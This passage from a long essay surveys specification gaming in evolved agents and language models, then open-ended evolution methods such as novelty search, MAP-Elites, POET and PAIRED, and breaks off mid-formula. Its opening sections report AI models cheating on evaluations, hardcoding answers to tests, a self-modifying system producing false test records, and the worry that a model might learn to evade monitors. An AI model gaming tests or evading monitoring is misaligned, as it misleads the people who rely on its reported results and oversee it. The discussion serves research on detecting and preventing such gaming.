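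Most language models learn by gradient methods, not by evolution, but their training also rewards high scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking during training may often cause specification gaming in use. A model can therefore game a test that was not part of its training.

This happened when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same software. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

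| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task properly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It fell back on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

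### Tests that reject good solutions

A score can also give zero to an agent that did what the designer wanted. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model reads a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the changed code passes tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

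They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so it would crash on most correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the percentages don't apply to the full set. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time was failing only 19%.

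GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter, remembered from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the description didn't mention. OpenAI examined other companies' models, and they could also reproduce original fixes or problem texts from memory. The faulty tests therefore favoured models that remembered the published answer over models that only fixed the fault.

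OpenAI has an interest in how people read its scores, but Epoch AI's independent results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, also labels the benchmark flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

Unfair tests can also encourage gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming problems and let them see the test files. The tests were fair for 145 of the problems, and the agents hardcoded answers to particular test cases in 4 of 435 attempts. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, and for some of these an agent had essentially no way to pass except by hardcoding. The agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these nine. Nine problems are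 too few for a precise rate, but the difference is very large.

### What the remedies miss

The usual safeguard is to test agents under conditions they haven't met. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping rows, while a hidden test checked both in one query. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones with each of three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

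Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, because an agent that writes every feature in good faith but connects them badly will also fail the hidden tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if incompetence were part of the problem. *EvilGenie* found both false alarms and missed hacks. Some legitimate programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and three programs by Claude Code passed both sets with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. Its hidden tests were a random part of the original set, so they missed the same kinds of cases as the visible ones. Hidden tests also stop being hidden once a designer uses their results to choose parents.

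Changing the world between generations removes only the patterns the designer thinks to change. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted agents to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible every generation, so that no genome could store the answer. But food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored the objects almost completely and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. Randomising the order of food and poison fixed this.

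Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. Two measures that each miss one exploit in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if they have the same blind spot. Adding more scores based on the physicists' carbon model would not have revealed that atoms can't share a position. Automated judges can share blind spots too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two language models agreed on 93.6% of runs about whether an agent had cheated, but each matched human reviewers on only 19 of 25 clear cases. That 76% probably understates their overall accuracy, because the reviewers' sample was aimed at disputed cases. But even where the two models agreed, the humans disagreed with them in 5 of 23 cases.

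Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their evolved agents regularly. Krcah's figures looked excellent until he saw the creatures move. Watching every lamp robot in a run of 100 generations would take 83 hours, but watching the best one from each generation takes 50 minutes. That is usually enough to catch a visible exploit, because an exploit that raises the score soon appears in the best agent. It wouldn't have caught the problem with Ellefsen's networks, which ate the right things. The researchers found that problem only when they examined the networks' connections.

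A language model can monitor agents at scale, but it makes errors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared four language-model judges on coding tasks. The most accurate caught 87% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other solutions, while two of the others caught only 67%. In a population of 100 agents where two cheat, the best judge would flag one or two of the cheaters and four or five agents that hadn't cheated. If the judge also decides which agents may reproduce, it becomes part of the fitness function, and the exploits it can't detect are the ones that spread. Ofria's test failed in this way. METR has a similar concern about language models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and says that a later model showing much less misbehaviour might have learned to avoid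 detection.

The remaining remedy is to repair the fault and run the search again. One repair may not be enough, since Krcah's second score had a loophole, the second carbon model had an error, and Ofria needed a third attempt. Even a clean run shows only that this search found no exploit. Keeping the scoring program out of the agents' reach removes one kind of fault. It would have protected GenProg's answer files, and it matters even more for systems that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced false test records. But the geometry project's scoring program was separate and fixed, and the early runs still exploited the count.

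### Bad specification or useful invention?

The real robots that Watson and colleagues evolved had the same layout as the lamp robot. The experimenters wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel. Many robots reached the light in other ways, such as backing into it or spinning toward it in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that the spinning design kept working at speeds where the textbook robot couldn't react in time, coped better with differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often. A score that required smooth forward driving would have rejected this better design, just as narrow tests reject good code.

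Antoine Cully and colleagues got a similar surprise when they evolved a wide range of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage. They sorted the gaits by how much each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk without using any of its feet. But one simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which would be useful if its feet were broken.

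Other cases are harder to classify. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved programs in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. The programs had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best to take one step too many. One population evolved a way of counting steps and stopped exactly at the end. People admire the step counter, but it used a regularity in the trial much as Ellefsen's networks did, and a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of another length. Still, counting steps is a way of using past experience, which is what Grabowski and colleagues were studying, whereas Ellefsen's networks didn't learn about objects as his team wanted.

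Lehman and colleagues call a result creative if it is both original and effective, so whether such cases count depends on what the result has to be effective for. A practical test is to change everything that will change in real use and see whether the agent still does the job. The spinning robots pass, since they were already real robots. The vibrating soft robots would fail in any world with solid ground. By the same test, Feldt's controllers were useless for landing aircraft but very good at finding an error in a simulator, and his experience led to research on using evolution to test software.

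These cases partly support the claim that intelligent behaviour has to be specified in advance. The specification matters, because the agents evolved what the score rewarded even where it differed from what the designer wanted. But Krcah, Ofria and the physicists each believed their specification was adequate, and discovered what was missing only when they saw the agents it produced. An experimenter who judges each machine afresh, as Turing's does, would at least have noticed that the tower wasn't jumping.

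## Can intelligent behaviour evolve without being specified?

Even a score that describes the goal correctly can keep evolution from reaching it. Some researchers have concluded that it is better not to score agents on the goal. They instead reward agents for doing something new, or leave them to survive and reproduce in a simulated world.

### Deception

Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, and it scores higher the closer it finishes to the exit in a straight line. It starts 100 centimetres away. One corridor leads to a dead end 20 centimetres from the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. The right route first leads away, to a point 130 centimetres from the exit, and then turns back.

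A robot that drives into the dead end outscores every robot on the right route that is still more than 20 centimetres from the exit. Once dead-end robots fill the population, a mutant that takes the first turn of the right route scores less than its parent, and selection removes it. The score is deceptive, because raising it leads the search away from the exit. It defines success correctly, since only a robot at the exit gets full marks, but it scores partial progress badly.

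In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer must push their fingers further in before getting free. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to know which intermediate steps lead to it, and so the more likely a score is to reward the wrong ones. Incremental evolution can lead a population around a dead end only if the designer already knows which steps lead to the goal.

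### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search keeps the usual loop of trials, selection and mutation but replaces the fitness score. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what an agent did in its trial. For the maze, they used the two coordinates of the point where the robot stopped.

After each trial, the program compares the new descriptor with those of the current population and those in an archive of earlier agents whose behaviour was new at the time. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

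ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the agent's descriptor, μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest descriptors, and the experimenter sets k. If k is 3, a robot that stops in the crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. A robot that stops partway along an empty corridor, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 40 and is much more likely to become a parent.

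The program adds a robot to the archive if its novelty passes a threshold. As more robots stop in the corridor, stopping there scores lower for novelty, so selection favours robots that go somewhere else. The archive makes the population less likely to drift back to places it has already explored. The novelty score doesn't include the exit, but a separate check ends the run when a robot gets there.

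Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots with six distance sensors and four sensors that showed the direction of the exit. They evolved the controllers with NEAT, the network-growing method Stanley and Miikkulainen used for their robot duel. They chose parents by closeness to the exit, by novelty or at random, and ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes. The dead ends in the hard maze were more deceptive.

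| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average trials needed | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. A simple lack of variety can't explain this, because NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition with the rest of the population.

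The result weakens the case for specification less than it seems to, because a designer with a map could score the length of the route still to travel, which falls steadily along the right path and stays high in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley reply that nobody has such a map for an ambitious goal, and they are right about intelligence.

Their second task was walking. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and its only input came from a contact sensor on each foot. Scoring by distance travelled, the obvious measure, at first favours robots that fall a long way over robots that make a clumsy attempt at a step. The descriptor for novelty search was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second.

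Over 50 runs of each method, the best robot from each run walked an average of 4.04 metres under novelty search and 2.88 metres when robots were scored on distance. The best robot overall walked 13.7 metres under novelty search and 6.8 metres under distance scoring. More than 40% of the distance-scored runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

On an open floor, though, one reliable way for a robot to stop somewhere new is to go farther than earlier robots. Using positions as the descriptor therefore comes close to rewarding distance, but doesn't penalise a robot that tries a different movement and falls sooner. Walking probably evolved partly because of Lehman and Stanley's choice of descriptor.

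Novelty search also exerts no pressure to improve a solution after finding it. Lehman and Stanley report that when Mouret repeated the maze experiment, selecting for novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but selecting for both novelty and closeness to the exit produced more exact solutions.

### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines a descriptor with a score in another way. The designer divides the range of possible behaviours into cells, each with room for one agent. The program tests some random agents and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the agent there, and tests the copy. If the cell matching the copy's behaviour is empty or holds an agent with a lower score, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy. The result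 is a map of the best agent found for each kind of behaviour.

MAP-Elites sorts agents into cells by behaviour, and each agent competes only with others in its cell. In the maze, a robot in the dead end can't displace one in a side corridor, even if it stops closer to the exit. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve gaits for their six-legged robot. The gait that used its elbows survived because it had no competitors in the cell for gaits with no foot contact.

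The map grows quickly with the length of the descriptor. Five levels of contact for each of six feet make 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, while a descriptor of twelve numbers with five levels each would need about 244 million. MAP-Elites also requires a score, such as walking speed. Its success is evidence against making every agent compete on one scale, but not against specifying what agents should do.

### Too many ways to be new

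If agents can behave in endless ways, a search for novelty might never reach the useful ones. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always count as novel by leaving in a slightly different direction, which took no skill at navigating corridors. Scoring robots on their closeness to the exit did no better, solving the maze in 2 of 100 runs.

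Lehman and Stanley also enlarged the descriptor without changing the maze. It recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, giving 400 numbers, instead of only its final position. Novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They credit NEAT, which starts with small networks and so tends to find simple, orderly behaviours before chaotic ones. The walls must have helped too, because they limit where the robot can go. The robot's position at one moment is also close to its position at the next, so the 400 numbers can vary far less freely than 400 independent numbers could.

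Making the descriptor cruder did little harm until it became very crude. When it recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot stopped in, the search took 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as with exact positions. The search did much worse when the descriptor recorded only the distance from the exit, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor gave robots in opposite parts of the maze the same value if they were equally far from the exit, so a useful new position could count as one already reached.

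For novelty search, the size of the behaviour space matters less than what it takes to do something new. In the walled maze, robots had to steer around obstacles to reach new places, which was the skill the experimenters wanted, but in the open maze they could reach new places without it. Novelty is an even worse guide for classifying pictures, because a program that puts 1,000 pictures into ten classes has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and nearly all of them are new and wrong. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search may not suit such problems unless someone adds artificial limits. A search for general intelligence would probably face the same difficulty, because an agent in a rich world can do endless new things that require no intelligence.

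### Evolution without a score

In ecological evolution, agents reproduce by surviving and gathering resources, and no program ranks them. Channon (1996) gave an early argument for this approach in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, and later worked on it with Robert Damper. Channon argued that people don't understand intelligence well enough to program it, so they have to build a system that outperforms its specification. Natural evolution did this without an explicit evaluation function. When two species shared a resource and one improved, the other had to improve or die out, so standards rose without anyone setting them. A designer who ranks agents by a guess at what intelligence involves gives up this advantage.

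Channon's example was a world that Sannier and Goodman built in 1987. Its creatures could detect food in neighbouring squares and move in eight directions. Food grew in two farms, and one had its summer while the other had its winter. A farm yielded less if the creatures had eaten too much or too little there the previous season. Two ways of life evolved. Farmers stayed in one farm, and nomads circled the world to pass through each farm in its summer. When the experimenters separated the two groups, the farmers survived but the nomads didn't, because the farms deteriorated between the nomads' visits.

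The argument shows why a score for intelligence will be incomplete, but an incomplete score can still be useful, as the earlier experiments with walking and navigation showed. Natural evolution produced intelligence, but that doesn't mean artificial evolution will do so quickly. Lehman and Stanley report that innovation seems to slow in artificial ecologies such as Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, and PolyWorld, whose agents evolved flocking and foraging. Channon's later world, Geb, passed a formal test for continuing innovation, but its creatures were still far less diverse and complex than those in nature.

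### The Harvard experiments

Those worlds were small by present standards. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built a world that could hold more than 60,000 agents at once to study how its size affected what evolved.

The world is a grid of land and water. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. Every action uses some water and energy. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes, so an agent can have a child only by collecting enough extra biomass to build the child's body. An agent that runs short of a resource loses health, and one that survives everything else dies of old age. A dead agent's resources fall to the ground where it died.

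Each agent has its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. The network's output determines whether the agent rests, moves, turns, eats, reproduces or, in some experiments, attacks. A child gets a copy of its parent's weights with a small random change to each. Agents don't learn or mix genes with a partner, so mutation is the only source of new behaviour.

Bejjani and colleagues ran one set of experiments on a simulated beach. In a typical run, the agents that started on land soon died of thirst while those in the water multiplied. Some of the swimmers then wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died. Their deaths moved biomass from the water to the land, until the water could no longer support the population. In one such run, where agents had no compass, they died out after about 185,000 steps. When agents were given a compass, some evolved to travel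 inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water. The researchers called this mining and counted it whenever loose biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

They did four runs of up to 2 million steps for each combination of world size and sensor:

| World (cells) | Starting agents | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: runs that died out | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: runs that died out |
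|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One population in the smallest world evolved mining but later died out. With a compass, mining appeared in every run only in worlds of 256 by 256 cells or more. Four runs is a small sample, but a set of 192 runs showed the same pattern. Populations in 128-by-128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in 512-by-512 worlds, and mining appeared in the larger worlds at about six times the rate in the smaller ones.

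Bejjani and colleagues also compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining appeared in all four large worlds but not reliably in the small ones. They infer that size changes the ecology, and that a large world doesn't behave like the average of many small ones.

A simpler reason may be that larger worlds have many more chances to produce the first miner, whose descendants can then spread everywhere. A 512-by-512 world has sixteen times the area of a 128-by-128 one. If 30% of small worlds evolved mining, and each sixteenth of a large world had the same independent chance, 99.7% of large worlds would evolve it. The paper gives the greater number of mutations as one advantage of large worlds.

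The other main experiments took place in open water, where agents could attack. Every agent had a compass, and some could also see the seven-by-seven patch of cells around them. An attack killed every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker.

| World (cells) | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
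| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents spent more time eating and less time moving than blind agents. In the 512-by-512 world, sighted agents ate in 53% of their actions, compared with blind agents' 40%. Sighted populations were larger at every world size, and the advantage grew from 29% in the smallest of these worlds to 177% in the largest.

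The evidence for hunting is weaker. Sighted agents killed more per attack than blind ones in large worlds, but not in the smallest one. Blind agents sometimes crowded into corners, where an attack could kill several neighbours without aiming, so kills per attack is an unreliable measure of skill. Agents that saw only three by three cells behaved much like blind ones, so eyesight had to reach further than that to be useful.

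An agent without memory can't plan a mining journey and remember the plan, but it can sense its own water supply and use a compass. A reflex such as "go inland when full, go toward the sea when thirsty" would therefore be enough to produce journeys that look planned. The agent's water level would then serve as its memory, as the robot's position against the wall did in the T-shaped maze. The behaviour is useful and nobody wrote a reward for it, but it is closer to Beer's minimally cognitive tasks than to general intelligence.

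Larger runs are possible, since 2 million steps of the biggest world with sighted agents take about 14 hours on one graphics processor. The agents' networks have about 22,500 weights each, and at two operations per weight they use about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations in that time, compared with Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ for natural evolution. The experiments don't show what would evolve with amounts of computation between these two.

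### Self-copying from random programs

The Harvard agents could reproduce from the start because the experimenters gave them an action for it. The programs in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without any means of reproduction. The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move, change or copy other bytes.

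In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one program of 128 bytes, ran it, and cut it in two again. A program could therefore overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing scored the programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. One was a short loop that copied itself backwards into its partner, which worked because its instructions read the same in both directions.

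Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the copiers came mainly from programs modifying one another. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off, and they happened in only 3 of 1,000 fresh soups stopped after 128 rounds. But this method detected copiers only after they had spread, so it couldn't measure how often one appeared and then died out.

Part of the same team later built a direct test for self-copying, which Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used to compare the soup with blind search:

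| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beat the simplest blind search by a factor of about six, but it needed about 53 times as many programs as the best blind search. The value 64 helped because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program containing it could more easily start copying at the right place in its partner. Copiers still needed interaction to spread, since they spread by overwriting other programs. But the results weaken the earlier claim that interaction mainly produced them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had also found self-copying programs in Lisp by random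 search.

Blind search through random strings can therefore find something as important as a self-copying program, provided it is short enough. Whether one appeared depended on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25. No self-copier appeared in either language after billions of program runs, although one inserted by hand often took over the pool of programs.

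Self-copying falls far short of intelligent behaviour. The simplest copiers do the same thing whatever their partner contains, so they don't need to sense or remember anything. In one version of the language Forth, a copier can be a single byte. Copying makes natural selection possible, but selection in the soup favours only copying and surviving well, so programs have no other problem to solve. After long runs, the Forth soups contained several competing copiers, but this variety does not amount to reasoning. Avida's programs could copy themselves from the start, yet they evolved the hardest logic function only when the experimenters also rewarded simpler ones.

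### What the designers still decided

Defenders of specification can argue that all these experimenters specified a great deal without calling it a goal. Lehman and Stanley chose to record each robot's final position, and gave every robot a sensor that pointed to the exit. They acknowledge that what is recorded has to suit the task. Recording distance from the exit instead cut the number of solved mazes from 39 to 11 out of 40. In the self-copying experiments, Knierim and colleagues made blind search about 300 times faster by using what they knew about the language.

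The Harvard experimenters' choices influenced what evolved just as much. Taking away the compass nearly eliminated mining on the beach. Halving the damage done by an attack made agents attack less often and less effectively, and their populations grew. Mining also depended on how much biomass the world contained at the start, how fast energy grew on it, and the shape of the land. In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, agents with a compass evolved mining in all four runs on an island, where walking straight east or west always led back to water. They evolved it in only two runs around a lake, where no such simple rule worked.

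But these choices aren't the same as specifying a behaviour. Nobody told the agents to fetch biomass from the land, and a step toward that behaviour was rewarded only if it helped an agent live or reproduce. Floreano and Mondada's robot learned to return to its charger in a similar way, although it was also scored on its driving. The experiments show that a designer doesn't have to specify the behaviour or the steps toward it, but they don't show that the designer can also leave out the conditions that make the behaviour worthwhile. Someone who wanted mining in particular would have to know enough about it to provide the shore, the food and the compass.

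### Breeders and ecosystems

In a 2026 paper on AI systems that can evolve, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes.

By this distinction, novelty search and MAP-Elites are both forms of breeding. In novelty search, the experimenter drops the goal, but a program still ranks every agent by a chosen measure, picks the parents and stops when a robot reaches the exit. The Harvard world is closer to an ecosystem because an agent reproduces whenever it has the resources, although the researchers wrote the world's rules and could switch it off.

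Without a score, a designer cannot directly favour a useful behaviour that doesn't help an agent reproduce. If one Harvard agent evolved a good memory that used more energy than it brought in, the memory would die out. A breeder could keep that agent and give it offspring, but the designer of an ecosystem could only change the world so that memory brought in more energy than it used, then run it again.

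A designer also can't forbid behaviour that selection happens to favour. In the beach environment, individual agents without a compass wandered ashore and starved their whole population. In open water, blind agents gathered in corners and killed one another. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra produced parasites, programs that used other programs' code to copy themselves.

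Breeding doesn't prevent cheating either. Ofria's programs stopped copying themselves during his test. But Ofria knew what he was trying to prevent, could measure whether he had succeeded, and could remove the programs that cheated. In an ecosystem without a stated purpose, a parasite is as successful as any other survivor, and people can object to it only by applying an outside standard.

Someone also has to notice when an ecology has produced worthwhile behaviour. Bejjani and colleagues watched their agents in a three-dimensional viewer, and they describe such tools as critical for discovering mining, which was not obvious from the numbers. An ecology suits a researcher who wants to learn what can evolve, but an engineer who needs a particular ability could run many simulations without getting it.

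## Can software design the environments and measures?

Bejjani and colleagues laid out the shores and food in their ecology, and Stanton chose the heights of his walls. Building a world by hand takes skill and limits agents to problems that somebody thought of. Researchers have therefore used software to design some of the worlds, the scores and the changes made to agents. In many of these systems, reinforcement learning trains the agents while evolution changes their environments or rewards.

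### Terrains that change with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training a separate walker on each course. The program makes new courses by altering copies of existing ones, perhaps by widening a gap or raising a stump. From time to time it also tries walkers on one another's courses. If one does better than a course's current walker, the program replaces the current walker with a copy of the better one.

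POET adds a new terrain to its collection only if it seems neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a new maze only if some current maze-solver could already get through it. Mazes could therefore become harder only by drift, and the program discarded even those that a solver could have learned to solve with a little practice. POET keeps a terrain that is slightly too hard for every walker if one seems likely to improve on it with training. This rule serves the same purpose as hand-designed stages, but the program finds the next stage by testing.

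Exchanging walkers between terrains helps when training gets stuck. Suppose a walker on flat ground learns to shuffle along on one knee, and every small change to its gait slows it down. A copy placed on terrain with stumps has to stand up to make progress. When POET tries the upright walker on flat ground, that walker may beat the one on its knee.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on hard terrains that POET had invented and solved. Neither direct training nor a curriculum that gradually built up to the same terrains solved them. Transferring walkers between terrains proved essential to POET's success. The comparison somewhat favours POET, because it had already solved the test terrains. Someone who needs a walker for one particular terrain can't be sure that POET will ever reach it. Still, the result agrees with the maze experiments on novelty search.

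People still chose the types of obstacle, the walkers' score and the limits for admitting a terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reported that the original POET had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

### Rewarding a designer for regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) argues that POET's hand-picked score threshold wastes computation, because POET generates and tests many terrains that it then discards. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains a third program to design the world, such as the layout of walls in a maze.

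The obvious ways to run such a designer fail. If it places walls at random, it scatters blocks about and rarely makes anything like a maze. If it earns reward whenever the agent fails, it walls in the goal. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the designer for the difference between the antagonist's score and that of the agent in training, the protagonist:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

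U is the total reward an agent collects in the maze, with later rewards discounted. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The designer gains nothing from a maze that both agents solve or that neither can. It does best with mazes that can be solved, but not yet by the protagonist. Once the protagonist masters the winding corridor, the regret on that maze falls to zero and the designer has to find a different one.

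Both agents make several attempts at each maze. The program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. If the antagonist scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 while the protagonist averages 0.2, the regret is 0.6. Using the antagonist's average instead would give only 0.15, although the antagonist has shown that the maze is solvable.

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the worst possible regret produces behaviour that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such behaviour exists and the rewards clearly separate success from failure. However, the proof uses the best achievable score in each world, while in practice the method uses the score of the antagonist, another learner that may not reach the best. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the measured regret is zero, as it is in a sealed one. The designer then earns no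 more reward for the solvable maze than for the sealed one, so a form of the bootstrap problem can reappear in the design of the world.

In experiments, PAIRED's mazes grew more complex during training, and its agents did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case layouts. Dennis and colleagues designed those unfamiliar mazes by hand. They also decided which parts of the world the software could move and what counted as reaching the goal.

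### Which tasks are worth learning?

A task can be suitably difficult and still not be worth learning. The lamp robot could practise stopping 41 centimetres from the lamp, then 42, then 43, and improve each time without learning much. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to pick out the interesting tasks. The model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it should have picked up what people find worthwhile, which nobody has managed to turn into a formula. Agents trained on tasks chosen this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen only because the agent was improving at them.

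*OMNI-EPIC* (Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune, 2024) uses language models to write each new environment as program code, then keeps only the environments judged interesting. Code can describe kinds of world that the researchers hadn't prepared, whereas POET can only vary its stock of obstacles and PAIRED can only move the parts it is given.

The criterion is still a human one, but the model learns it from text without anyone stating it, and it is hard to check. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, found that methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct are well established, but methods for measuring its diversity, complexity and faithfulness to the real world are under-researched. A generator could therefore produce thousands of working environments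 that all exercise much the same skill.

### Making computer tasks harder

A terminal agent is a language model that works by typing commands into a computer. Each of its training environments consists of an instruction, some files and programs, and tests that check whether the agent has followed the instruction. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes eight attempts at a task and the training favours the better ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

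Fan and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, tried to keep tasks at a useful difficulty by making existing ones harder. They collected 47,678 environments and kept 127 after checks on quality, solvability and difficulty. Newly generated environments that passed the same checks brought the pool to 500.

They treat a solution as a series of steps, each with a situation the agent faces and a skill it applies. The difficulty of the task is

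Σ [−log p(situation) − log p(skill, given the situation)]

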